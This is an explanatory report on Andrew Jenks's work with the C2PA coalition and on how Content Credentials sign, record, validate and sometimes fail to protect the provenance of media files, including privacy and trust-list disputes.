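# Andrew Jenks on Content Credentials and the C2PA specification

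## Who Andrew Jenks is and what Content Credentials are for

Content Credentials are digitally signed records that show where a picture, video, sound recording or document came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the specification for them. Six technology and media organisations set up this standards body in February 2021. "Provenance", an art-trade term for a painting's ownership history, here means the origin and history of any piece of content. Andrew Jenks, who has led Microsoft's work on media provenance, chaired C2PA for most of its first five years and in that role explained the system to engineers, marketers and journalists.

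### Why ordinary metadata and detectors fall short

Most digital photographs contain metadata. The camera records the date, its model name and often the location, and editing software may add the photographer's name. But anyone can change these fields with free software, and the altered file looks no different from an unaltered one. Someone could put yesterday's date on a ten-year-old picture of a flood within seconds.

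Another approach is to examine the picture itself. Detection programs learn the statistical traces that image generators leave behind and use them to estimate how likely a file is to be synthetic. These estimates become less reliable as generators improve. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, a presentation for the news-industry standards body IPTC, described the contest between generators and detectors as an arms race with "no end in sight" and argued that proving what is real is easier than detecting what is fake. In *Introduction to Content Credentials*, Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, also argued for supplying information instead of guessing. That information would address the practical questions in Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*: where a file came from, whether anyone edited it, and who vouches for it.

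To answer them, C2PA relies on cryptography that banks and software companies have used for decades, starting with the hash. The last digit of a bank card number is calculated from the digits before it, so a web shop can reject a mistyped number. A hash does something similar for a whole file. A program runs every byte through a fixed calculation that produces a short value. With the common SHA-256 method, that value is 256 bits long whether the input is one word or a feature film. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can make up a card number that passes the shop's check, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. One drawback is that saving a photo at slightly lower quality changes its hash even though the picture looks the same.

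A forger can alter a photo and compute a new hash for it, so the signer also adds a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the hash, and nobody can produce a fitting signature without the private key. An Android phone makes the same check before it updates an app, confirming that the developer who signed the old version also signed the new one.

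The public key is only a number, so a stranger cannot tell whose it is. A signing certificate ties the key to a name. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who holds the key and signs the certificate, much as a government issues a passport. A border officer who has never met the traveller relies on the government having checked their identity.

Suppose a newspaper signs a photo of a flood. If someone retouches the water level, the file no longer matches the signed hash. The match also fails if someone copies the newspaper's signed record onto a different picture. A forger can write a new record for the retouched photo, but has to sign it with another key and therefore under another name. Cryptography does not prevent the forger from deleting the record. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, compared Content Credentials to the label in a piece of clothing, which people can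 cut out, leave off or counterfeit.

### From AMP to C2PA

Jenks's involvement began with a Microsoft research project. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, described its origins on a Microsoft blog when C2PA launched. At Davos in early 2019, the director of a major news organisation watched several deepfake videos with Horvitz and asked what anyone could do about them. Horvitz sketched an answer that combined watermarks, strong security and a way to track permitted changes. He then recruited colleagues including the signal-processing expert Henrique Malvar and the security specialist Paul England. They wanted a "glass-to-glass" system, running from the camera to the viewer's screen, that would pass or fail a file depending on whether anyone had changed it beyond normal production and transmission. Horvitz named Jenks, who then led Azure Media Security in Microsoft's cloud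 business, among the researchers and engineers who turned the early sketches into Authentication of Media via Provenance, or AMP.

AMP stored provenance records separately from the media files. *Fighting the fakes*, Smith's spring 2025 interview with Jenks for the magazine *Technology Record*, describes how a content provider uploads a manifest (one provenance record) for each piece of media to a central database, where a browser can look it up. Microsoft took the idea to news organisations, and in 2020 it started Project Origin with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and *The New York Times*. In Origin's proof of concept, a publisher signs the hash of a video when publishing it. The signature and hash go into a ledger, and the publisher gets a receipt. The viewer's browser or video player then checks the ledger and shows whether the publisher has certified the file.

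Adobe had meanwhile launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 for a different purpose, to give photographers and designers a way to claim their work. When Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition, C2PA (2021) announced that it would unify the two efforts' technical specifications, while each kept promoting adoption in its own community. The coalition published a draft specification in September 2021 and version 1.0 in January 2022.

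The combined standard goes beyond AMP's pass or fail result, because Content Credentials hold a log of what people did to a file and viewers decide what to make of it. Jenks has pushed this further since generative AI entered ordinary editing software. In *Transparency and Trust* (2024), a podcast interview written up by Avid, which makes editing systems for broadcasters, he called the question of whether AI created an image "passe". He wanted to know which parts AI had altered, how, and at what point in the work, and he admitted that the media industry did not yet have the vocabulary for this.

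Jenks told Smith that the coalition had grown from a handful of members in 2021 to over 250. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications of Content Credentials. It probably counted members of Adobe's separate Content Authenticity Initiative as affiliates, since the initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* also gave its own membership as more than 6,000. The rise from 250 to 6,000 in a year therefore doesn't measure the coalition's growth. Joining the initiative also doesn't mean that a member is running a working product.

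The steering committee gives a better idea of who matters. Sony joined in 2022; the advertising group Publicis in 2023; Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in 2024; and TikTok in July 2026. Jenks welcomed Twitter in May 2021 as a company that could help prove the design at worldwide scale, but when Google joined in February 2024, the committee list in C2PA (2024) no longer included Twitter or Arm.

### Jenks's roles, and who chairs C2PA now

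Jenks has worked in computing for more than thirty years. Microsoft's undated profile, *Andrew Jenks*, describes him as head of the Azure Media Security team and leader of the company's media provenance effort. He also directs PlayReady, the copy-protection system that over a thousand streaming services use, and represents Microsoft in the Blu-ray Disc Association. C2PA's announcements listed him as principal program manager in January 2022 and as director of media provenance by October 2023.

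Jenks was already chair of the coalition in May 2021, three months after its founding, when C2PA's announcement about Twitter (2021) quoted him under that title. It is less clear when his term ended. ITIF's *Andrew Jenks* shows that the Washington think tank billed him as chair for an event on 5 November 2025. But ITIF's *Context Matters* (2025), the page for an event of the same title, gives the date as 5 March 2026, so the event may have moved and the billing may only show who was chair when ITIF planned it. By 24 March 2026, Dan Dzuban of Sony was acting chair, according to CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* (2026). In July, C2PA's announcement about TikTok (2026) quoted Clement Wolf as chair. ITIF's *Clement Wolf* lists Wolf as director of responsible AI strategy at Google's trust and safety division.

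Jenks therefore probably left the chair between the autumn of 2025 and March 2026, with Dzuban standing in before Wolf. No exact date has been found, and C2PA's news page, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no headline about a change. Jenks's Microsoft profile still lists him as chair and is evidently out of date. His current role is uncertain. IBC's *Andrew Jenks*, an undated speaker profile for the broadcasting trade show in Amsterdam, gives his title as executive director of the coalition but calls him its chair in the text below. The last dated evidence of him at Microsoft is a company report from January 2026.

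### What he has said in public

Jenks has left a thin record for someone who chaired C2PA for so long. Much of it consists of two- or three-sentence quotations in C2PA announcements. Press offices often draft or polish such statements, so they are better evidence of the coalition's position than of Jenks's own thinking. Their emphasis did change over time. In September 2021, C2PA's announcement of the draft specification quoted him describing a collaboration to "protect people from fabricated and manipulated media". By February 2024, when he welcomed Google to the coalition, he wanted an approach that "empowers people to make decisions", which is a more modest aim and closer to what a signed record can do.

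The interviews are more useful. Avid's is the liveliest, and the company released the full conversation as a podcast. The episode's page, Avid's *Making the Media S5E07* (2024), has a biography and a short quotation but no transcript. Jenks also gave a presentation on the C2PA standard in action with Andy Parsons of Adobe and Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, according to the agenda for CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*, an event at the Washington think tank. The longest document with his name on it is the January 2026 report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). It evaluates signed provenance, imperceptible watermarks (hidden signals in the content itself) and fingerprinting, which recognises a file by its overall appearance or sound. Jenks is one of twelve authors, along with Horvitz, Malvar and England from the AMP days, and nothing in the report counts as his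 personal view.

### One technology, three stories

Jenks told Avid that he explains Content Credentials differently depending on the audience. Technical people understand them as a security enhancement, marketers as brand protection, and journalists as a way of "transporting attribution" along with their material. Each description emphasizes a different part of the same mechanism.

The engineers' version relies on the hash and the signature. Security here means integrity, so a check will expose any change to the file after signing. Content Credentials don't keep a file secret or control who uses it, unlike Jenks's other product, PlayReady, which encrypts a film so that only an authorised device can play it. A photo with Content Credentials opens on any device, and anyone can copy it.

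For marketers, the certificate matters more. A company that signs its advertisements gives platforms and customers a way to tell them from imitations. In C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023), a Publicis executive spoke of keeping clients' brands safe from synthetic content. Signing only works if people look for the signature, since a customer who doesn't expect one won't be suspicious of an unsigned imitation. The advertising trade also wants things that C2PA does not provide. IPTC reported that at a summit in Toronto in April 2026, Jeremy Lockhorn of the American Association of Advertising Agencies asked for a way to validate advertisers and a standard for what metadata to include, and pointed out that C2PA does not specify the metadata.

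The journalists' version needs the most qualification. A photographer's credit is usually in the caption, so it is lost when somebody reposts only the picture. A signed record can carry the name inside the file. But Tim Murphy of Pixelstream told the same summit that version 2.0 of C2PA's core specification had removed the "who". The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate group, now provides a way to put it back, which news publishers can support with a certificate from IPTC's list of verified publishers. Murphy compared a plain Content Credential to the nutrition label on a can of soup and the added identity to the brand name on the front. Bruce MacCormack, who worked on media provenance at CBC/Radio-Canada before C2PA existed and now chairs IPTC's provenance committee, said "C2PA alone is insufficient." A newsroom that relied on Jenks's description and adopted only the core standard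 would not get dependable attribution to a named journalist or publisher.

Jenks called Content Credentials "a Swiss army knife", meaning an underlying technology that makes many different uses possible. The comparison is fair, because C2PA defines a format for the records and a way to check them, but leaves others to decide what the records are for. Those uses can be nearly opposite. According to C2PA's announcement about OpenAI (2024), OpenAI attached Content Credentials to pictures from its DALL·E 3 model, where they identify an image as machine-made. Truepic put them in a mobile camera to show that a photo is a genuine capture. TikTok uses them, together with invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations, to label AI-generated videos.

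Because of this flexibility, a buyer who reads that a product "supports Content Credentials" learns very little about whether it suits a particular job. Jenks told Smith that Content Credentials are stronger in combination with watermarking and fingerprinting, which can help recover a record after someone has stripped it from the file. He also called educating the public, from children to senior citizens, "imperative".

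## How a manifest is made and how it records edits

Every use of Content Credentials that Jenks described depends on a manifest. To make one, software writes statements about a file, hashes the content, gathers the statements and the hash into a claim, signs the claim and attaches the result to the file.

For example, a photographer uses a camera that supports Content Credentials to photograph a flooded street. A picture editor at a newspaper crops the photo, uses generative AI to fill in a corner where the camera strap got into the frame, and exports it. The newspaper's publishing system then shrinks the picture for the website and signs the final file.

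### From the shutter to a signed file

The camera's software first creates the assertions, each a single statement about the file. In its answers to common questions, C2PA (2025) counted 20 standard kinds. Every ordinary manifest needs two of them: a list of actions, and a hash that ties the manifest to the content. For the flood picture, the list has one action, "created", labelled as a digital capture. The camera may also add its make and model, its GPS position and a thumbnail. At this stage the assertions are plain data that anyone could change.

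Next comes the hash of the picture, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The camera leaves out the part of the file where the manifest will go, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. The hash guards against two kinds of fraud, altering the picture and moving its manifest to a different one. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by only one byte, but their full SHA-256 values look unrelated:

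```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

Only three of the 64 characters match in position, fewer than the average of four for two unrelated hashes. Changing one byte of a 20-megabyte photograph alters its hash just as thoroughly. A failed match therefore shows that the file changed, but not whether the change affected a speck of dust or a face.

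A matching hash doesn't always cover everything in the file. Since version 2.2 of the specification, a tool may leave ordinary metadata fields out of the hash. A newspaper can then correct a caption without breaking the match, but anyone else can also change it.

The camera now builds the claim, which lists every assertion with its hash. If someone deletes the GPS position or changes the date, the assertions no longer match the claim. One of the assertions contains the picture's hash, so the camera can protect the picture and all the assertions by signing just this short claim. The claim also separates assertions the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, so a reader can give them different weight.

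The camera signs the claim with its private key so that a forger can't just recompute the hashes. It can also request a time-stamp from an outside authority, which proves that the file and manifest existed at that moment and keeps the signature usable after the signing certificate expires. If the camera has no internet connection, as may happen in a flooded town, C2PA allows another tool to add the time-stamp later, but only while the certificate is still valid.

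Finally, the camera embeds the manifest in the JPEG. Other tools may store it in a separate file or online, which helps with formats that can't hold an embedded manifest.

### Three manifests for one photograph

The editing program adds a second manifest and leaves the camera's in place. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends making a manifest at significant events, such as creation or export, because signing takes work and may require online services. One signature at export therefore covers the picture editor's whole session.

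The new manifest starts with the action "opened", which points to the camera's photograph as an ingredient. The ingredient entry gives the relationship, "parent", and contains a hash of the camera's manifest, so nobody can later substitute a different one. The publishing system does the same with the exported picture. With invented dimensions, the three manifests look like this:

| Signing tool | Picture size in pixels | Actions | Ingredient |
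|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 6,000 × 4,000 | Created (digital capture) | None |
| Editing program | 5,400 × 3,600 | Opened; cropped; edited with generative AI in the lower right corner | The camera's photograph, as parent |
| Publishing system | 1,800 × 1,200 | Opened; resized; published | The editing program's export, as parent |

Ingredients can have other relationships to the file. If the picture editor had pasted in a boat from another photograph, the program would list the boat picture as a "component" and add the action "placed". A prompt typed into an AI tool counts as an "input".

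The website's file contains all three manifests but only the final version of the picture. A reader's software can match that version against the publishing system's hash. It can also check the camera's signature, but it can't recompute the hash of the camera's original because the file no longer contains those pixels. C2PA's explainer says that each tool instead checks an ingredient when adding it and writes the result into the new manifest. To know whether the published picture began as the camera's photograph, a reader therefore depends on the editing program having done this check properly.

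### Which parts, how and when

A manifest this detailed can show which parts of a picture AI altered, how, and at what point in the work, which are the questions Jenks raised with Avid in December 2024. In the flood photograph, the AI fill measures 600 by 500 pixels, or about 1.5 percent of the exported picture. A yes-or-no label would be misleading because it would group the photograph with either untouched photographs or scenes generated entirely by a model.

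Jenks said that the industry lacked the vocabulary for describing AI edits, but the specification already had places to record them. C2PA had added a source type for each action in October 2022 and a way to mark regions in April 2023. Agreement on how to use these features took longer, and developers got a detailed guide only in July 2026, when C2PA published *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026).

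Following that guide, the editing program would record a rectangle that starts 4,800 pixels across and 3,100 down, to answer Jenks's first question. For the second, it would record the action's name, the program's name and version, and a source type meaning that generative AI augmented, corrected or enhanced the picture. For the third, it would record the time of the action, whose manifest sits between the camera's and the newspaper's. C2PA's examples use the same method to mark a speaker's face between seconds 32.5 and 47 of a video, and paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF.

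When the newspaper shrinks the picture to 1,800 pixels wide for the web, a rectangle marked at pixel 4,800 would fall outside it. C2PA prefers percentages for files that someone may rescale. The filled corner starts 88.9 percent across and 86.1 percent down at any size.

The vocabulary is still coarse. Removing grain from the flood picture and adding a fictional rescue boat could both carry the "augmented, corrected or enhanced" source type, and only an optional description would distinguish them. C2PA's own examples are also inconsistent. One labels the removal of a tree with that source type, while another labels an AI enhancement of an existing file with the type defined for works made entirely by a model. The second label may make sense if it describes only what the model contributed, but software that searches for it could then report an enhanced photograph as synthetic.

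Jenks is right about edited photographs, but he goes too far in calling the question of whether AI created something "passe". If a video was made entirely from a prompt, that is still the first thing a viewer needs to know.

### What changed from version to version

The table shows how the edit record developed, using the most relevant changes from the version history in C2PA (2026), the specification's version 2.3. The entry for version 2.4 comes from the July guide.

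| Version | Date | Main changes for the edit record |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | October 2022 | Source type for each action |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Marked regions |
| 2.0 | January 2024 | No named people in the core format; created and gathered assertions kept apart |
| 2.1 | September 2024 | "Created" or "opened" mandatory; checks on ingredients mandatory |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Option to leave ordinary metadata out of the hash |
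| 2.3 | December 2025 | Live video and plain text; more precise actions |
| 2.4 | By July 2026 | AI disclosure assertion |

When C2PA announced version 2.3 in February 2026, it led with support for live video. A live broadcast has no finished file to hash, so the broadcaster has to secure the stream segment by segment. Version 2.3 also extended manifests to plain text, Ogg Vorbis audio and very large AVI videos.

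The smaller changes in version 2.3 matter more for the flood photograph. That version introduced separate actions for proportional resizing and for added markup, so the publishing system can record precisely how it shrank the picture. It also recommended that every action list indicate whether it is complete. Before that, a reader who saw only "opened" and "cropped" often couldn't tell whether the program had made other edits without recording them.

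Version 2.4 added an assertion for details about the AI model. It must include the model's type and may also include the model's name, the scientific field of the content and the degree of human oversight, for instance "prompt-guided". The model's name would show a reader which model produced the new pixels in the filled corner. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) described the assertion as going well beyond a binary "AI-generated" label, which is close to what Jenks had asked for. But because most of the fields are optional, a tool can comply while disclosing very little.

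### What the history leaves out

An edit history contains only what the signing tools recorded. Suppose the picture editor had used AI to fill in the corner in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, then cropped the result in the signing program. The new manifest would accurately list "opened" and "cropped" but omit the AI fill. If the first program had discarded the camera's manifest, the history would start with a file of unknown origin. If it had kept the manifest, the hash would no longer match, which would reveal a change but not the use of AI.

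C2PA's explainer accepts that provenance can be incomplete, for example after a crop in a tool that doesn't support C2PA. It argues that whoever signs the next manifest "implicitly attests" to the crop, so people who trust that signer can still trust the file. This works for a newspaper that answers for everything it publishes, but less well for a software company, which can't vouch for what happened before its program opened the file. Since version 2.0, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, so this weaker case is common.

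Tools that support the standard can also leave gaps. C2PA allows them to leave out which region was edited, because some editing tools don't work on clearly defined areas. Its guide also covers the possibility that a tool will prune or summarise a branch of the history and keep only the fact that AI was involved. A short history may therefore result from light editing, sparse recording or later trimming.

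### The privacy dispute

A fuller record also reveals more about the people who made or appear in a picture. The camera's manifest may show exactly where the photographer stood, and its thumbnail may still include a bystander whom an editor cropped out. AI tools may store the prompt, and C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information.

C2PA holds that nobody has to identify themselves. It removed named people in version 2.0 and called this a philosophical change. Identity is now an optional addition. *Identity Assertion* (2024), from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets people or organisations prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in making a file. The signature would come from the camera whether or not the flood photographer added a name this way.

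*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 report from the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, disputes how much protection this gives. Its main argument is that although the specification calls for creators to have a choice, a company that builds a camera or an app could override it. The report also points out that any system in the chain can read all the metadata that nobody has redacted, which is far more than an ordinary viewer sees. An election specialist who had tested C2PA on an observation mission warned that metadata identifying a particular smartphone and its owner could lead to persecution.

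The human rights group WITNESS, another critic, takes part in C2PA and described that experience in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025). In July 2026 it published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, with Jacobo Castellanos as lead author. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the report sets out seven scenarios and three routes to harm: misuse of regulation, "architectural capture" and failures of implementation. Journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among the most exposed. WITNESS does not want to abandon the technology. At the launch, Castellanos called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, and asked for safeguards while the system is still taking shape.

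C2PA does not appear to have replied directly to either report. Its published position is that Content Credentials are optional, that the core specification does not cover identity and that people can redact sensitive assertions. C2PA's explainer describes a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which redacts the defender's details before the footage goes to court. The redacting tool deletes the assertion and declares the deletion in its own claim, so that later checks can distinguish a declared redaction from tampering.

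That answer meets only part of the criticism. Redaction doesn't change copies that people have already shared, and someone could follow a watermark to a stored manifest from before the deletion. The specification "strongly" encourages companies to give creators control over what goes into the record, but companies that prefer to collect more don't have to comply. In its harms assessment, as quoted by the World Privacy Forum, C2PA accepts that redacted information "may still be accessible". The assessment also describes how governments that issue digital certificates to all citizens could use them to persecute journalists, if the law required journalists to attach their identity to what they post. The critics and the coalition agree on much of the risk but differ over whether advice to companies is enough to contain it.

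Redaction also leaves the signature in place. If a camera signs every picture with its own certificate, anyone can link the pictures to one another, even if none of them carries a name. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) explores ways to give signers anything from a pseudonym to full anonymity. One example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters without revealing a name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could then force it to hand over the name.

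## How a file is checked: signature, trust list and missing credentials

A reader who finds the flood photograph on the newspaper's website can open it in a validator, software that checks the manifest's signature, who signed it, and whether it matches the file. Young and colleagues, the Microsoft team that included Jenks, describe these checks. Each check can fail for innocent reasons as well as bad ones.

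### From finding the manifest to matching the hash

The validator first looks for a manifest. If the file has none, the check stops there, and the reader has learned nothing about the picture.

If the file has Content Credentials, the validator uses the public key from the signing certificate to verify the signature on the claim. It also recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the value in the claim. A mismatch means that the record has changed since it was signed. Someone may have changed the date, or faulty software may have damaged the file.

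The validator then checks who signed the record. The certificate names the newspaper's publishing system and carries a certificate authority's signature. A larger authority may have vouched for that one, so the validator follows the chain up until it reaches an authority on its trust list. If it never reaches one, the record may be intact, but the reader has no good reason to believe the name on the certificate, because anyone can make a certificate with a famous newspaper's name in it.

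Finally, the validator hashes the picture and compares the result with the signed hash. A mismatch can indicate tampering or a manifest copied from another file, but a program that ignores Content Credentials can also cause one just by saving the picture again.

C2PA (2025) defines three states for a manifest. It is "well-formed" if software can read it, "valid" if the signature and hashes also check out, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also traces back to the trust list. A photographer who signs pictures with free software and a homemade certificate produces manifests that are valid but not trusted. A forger can do the same, and the validator can't tell the two apart.

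According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature shows only that a specific key signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since. The signed statements may still be false, even when the file is rated "trusted".

A file can also pass the check when some of the details shown to the reader have been altered. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro for their independent security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). A C2PA-certified validator displayed the false location and reported no problem, because the phone leaves the location out of the hash.

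### Who gets onto the trust list

C2PA's trust list contains certificate authorities rather than cameras or newspapers. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, these authorities issue certificates to products that C2PA has admitted. A second list covers the authorities used for time-stamps.

C2PA wrote an official trust list into version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, but validators kept using an interim list that C2PA maintained informally. The Conformance Program replaced that arrangement. C2PA soft-launched the program at a summit in New York in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

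A company that wants its camera or editing software to sign trusted records now applies to the program for an evaluation. If the product passes, a certificate authority on the trust list can issue its certificate. In some cases, the device must first supply hardware evidence that nobody has tampered with it. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the authorities set their own fees, and applicants don't have to join the coalition.

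The coalition calls its requirements "stringent", but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification depends largely on what companies report about themselves and involves no examination of how the product works or of its source code. They also found no defined security requirements for validators. Their full study tested version 0.1 of the program, so C2PA may have tightened some of this since.

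The Content Authenticity Initiative confirms that C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, as planned. Nobody can add certificates to the list now, but existing ones work until they expire. Validators may still use it, but only if they distinguish its signers from those on the official list.

The changeover is incomplete. In February 2026, C2PA's public Verify tool still used the interim list, and in October C2PA still cited it as an example of a tool that uses that list. A validator that relies only on the frozen interim list may treat a company admitted in 2026 as an unknown signer.

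### The gatekeeper objection

Fortune (2025) warned that companies adopting C2PA take on "dependence on a trust system controlled by Big Tech players". Several companies on C2PA's steering committee make products that need certificates. The World Privacy Forum also objects that certified authorities decide what counts as trusted, and that a file can look suspect just because it lacks metadata. Someone who chooses not to take part could therefore be at a disadvantage.

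C2PA's supporters reasonably reply that the specification is free to use, and the Content Authenticity Initiative compares the Conformance Program to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Paquin, one of Jenks's co-authors on the Microsoft report, points out that each validator is responsible for choosing which lists to trust. IPTC already runs one for the news industry, a list of verified publishers that includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

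The C2PA coalition doesn't control who may sign a file or publish a competing trust list, but it has much more influence over which signers people believe. Every conforming validator must consult C2PA's list, and most people will use whichever validator comes with their phone or social network. An honest photographer whose software isn't on that list will show up as an unknown signer, however many other lists exist.

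### Security levels and a false photograph

Certificates issued under the Conformance Program include the product's Assurance Level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed. When Google announced the Pixel 10, Lynch and Hanna (2025) wrote that its camera app had reached Level 2, the highest level defined at the time.

Phones seemed like good candidates for a high level. Young and colleagues called secure signing on them "relatively tractable", because a phone can protect an app from tampering by the phone's owner and report whether the expected software is running. On a desktop computer, the owner can usually alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest.

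In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a false image could carry a trusted credential from the Pixel camera app. By Buchanan's account, Google then appears to have removed the "Captured with a camera" label from a video he had posted on YouTube. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have made a public statement about the demonstration.

Removing a label from one video doesn't withdraw trust from the certificate used to sign it. The demonstration also weakens the case for treating Level 2 as proof that a camera took a picture. A level describes the protections C2PA expects a product to have, and those protections can fail after the evaluation. The level can still help a newsroom rank sources, but a disputed photograph needs other evidence, such as the photographer's testimony or other pictures of the same scene.

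C2PA tells the public that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. This is true of forging a signature without access to the key, but not of false credentials in general.

### Withdrawing trust from a signer

When a signing key is no longer safe, the certificate authority can revoke the key's certificate, which means people should stop relying on it even though it hasn't expired. This only works if validators check whether the certificate has been revoked.

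Validators don't always report that a certificate has been revoked. After Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues later ran the image through two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

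C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. A validator that does check must ask about the particular certificate, which can reveal whose pictures someone is looking at. C2PA forbids validators from downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such a list would protect privacy better, and they seem right, since downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate the reader is checking.

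The Content Authenticity Initiative gives another reason for skipping the online check, which is that a trusted time-stamp can show that someone signed the file while the certificate was valid. But a time-stamp doesn't identify who used the key. If a thief obtains a key in September and the authority revokes the certificate in November, the thief's forgeries from October will have time-stamps from when the certificate was still valid.

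Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker could replace a time-stamp without the validator detecting it. They also found that a picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot program passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA says that content signed during an interim certificate's lifetime will always count as valid under the older trust model, so archives need to test whether their validators treat it that way. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

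Apple has built a separate system, announced in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the camera sensor itself signs the raw picture with a key it generated in the factory. Apple's servers later check that signature and sign a viewable version. If pictures from one sensor differ too much from what Apple's sensors should produce, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor. This lets Apple deal with a single compromised camera, but Apple alone makes the decision, and it keeps its fraud-detection model private.

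### When there is no manifest

Most files never reach the signature check, and Young and colleagues expect the majority to produce no provenance result until C2PA is more common. The camera may not have made a manifest, or the photographer may have turned the feature off. A screenshot creates a new file without the old record, and some social networks remove metadata when people upload a picture. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence that a picture is either real or fake.

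Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often platforms keep credentials. In February 2026, the Microsoft team tested a single AI-generated image on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the CR icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the examples show an AI label only after the uploader chose to declare the image AI-generated. The test covered what the platforms displayed, not what they kept in the file.

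In April, Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) gave a bleaker description, saying that a viewer who finds an image on Instagram or X gets no verifiable provenance, even if the photographer signed it in the camera. Messaging apps are getting better at showing provenance. In September, Sood's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026) reported that Android users could now open a photo's details and see how it was made, if the file had Content Credentials.

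The law may push platforms further. As Young and colleagues described the California AI Transparency Act in January 2026, large platforms will have four duties from January 2027:

- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard;
- keep that data where this is technically feasible;
- show users when it reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it;
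- let users inspect it.

California was still amending the act at the time, so the date may have changed. The Microsoft team also worried that "widely adopted" standards would include ordinary, unsigned camera metadata. If somebody uploads a screenshot that has no manifest, the platform has none to preserve.

### Jenks's "durable" credential

In his interview with Smith, Jenks said the answer to stripping was to add a watermark and a fingerprint to the signed manifest. He called the result a "durable Content Credential".

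A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that can hold a short identification number. If the newspaper had added one to the flood photograph, a detector could read the number from a copy and use it to look up the manifest in a database. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive resizing or compression that would destroy attached metadata. However, detection is probabilistic, and skilled attackers can remove or forge watermarks.

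Fingerprinting does not alter the picture. Software makes a coarse version of the image, computes a short value (the fingerprint) from it and searches a database for similar values. Unlike the hashes in a manifest, the fingerprint should stay much the same after small changes. That tolerance also causes errors, since two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning may not change its fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches.

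### Sixty combinations of results

To find out how much the three methods achieve together, the team listed the results a validator could get. It assumed that a secure cloud service had made and signed the file, and that databases linked its watermark and fingerprint to the stored manifest.

An attached manifest can be missing, present with the wrong hash, or present with the right one. The watermark has five possible results. It can lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that doesn't, or to an empty place in the database; the validator may also find no watermark or be unable to run the check. The fingerprint has the same five. Multiplying 3 × 5 × 5 gives 75 combinations, but the report's appendix lists only 60:

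| Attached manifest | Combinations | High confidence | Low | Lowest | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Present, hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Present, hash matches | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 12 |

The report doesn't explain the 15 omissions, but the team apparently left out results that seemed to contradict each other. In nine of the 15, the watermark leads to a manifest that matches the file exactly, but the fingerprint doesn't find a matching one. In five, the attached manifest matches, but the watermark leads to one that doesn't. In the last, the attached manifest matches, the watermark's manifest is missing from the database, and the fingerprint leads to a manifest that doesn't match.

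Those five are less contradictory than they look. If someone edits a watermarked picture and signs the new version, the new manifest will match, but the old watermark will still point to the earlier manifest. The team describes the table as illustrative rather than exhaustive, so the number 60 has no special significance. Adding the missing rows wouldn't create a new way to reach high confidence.

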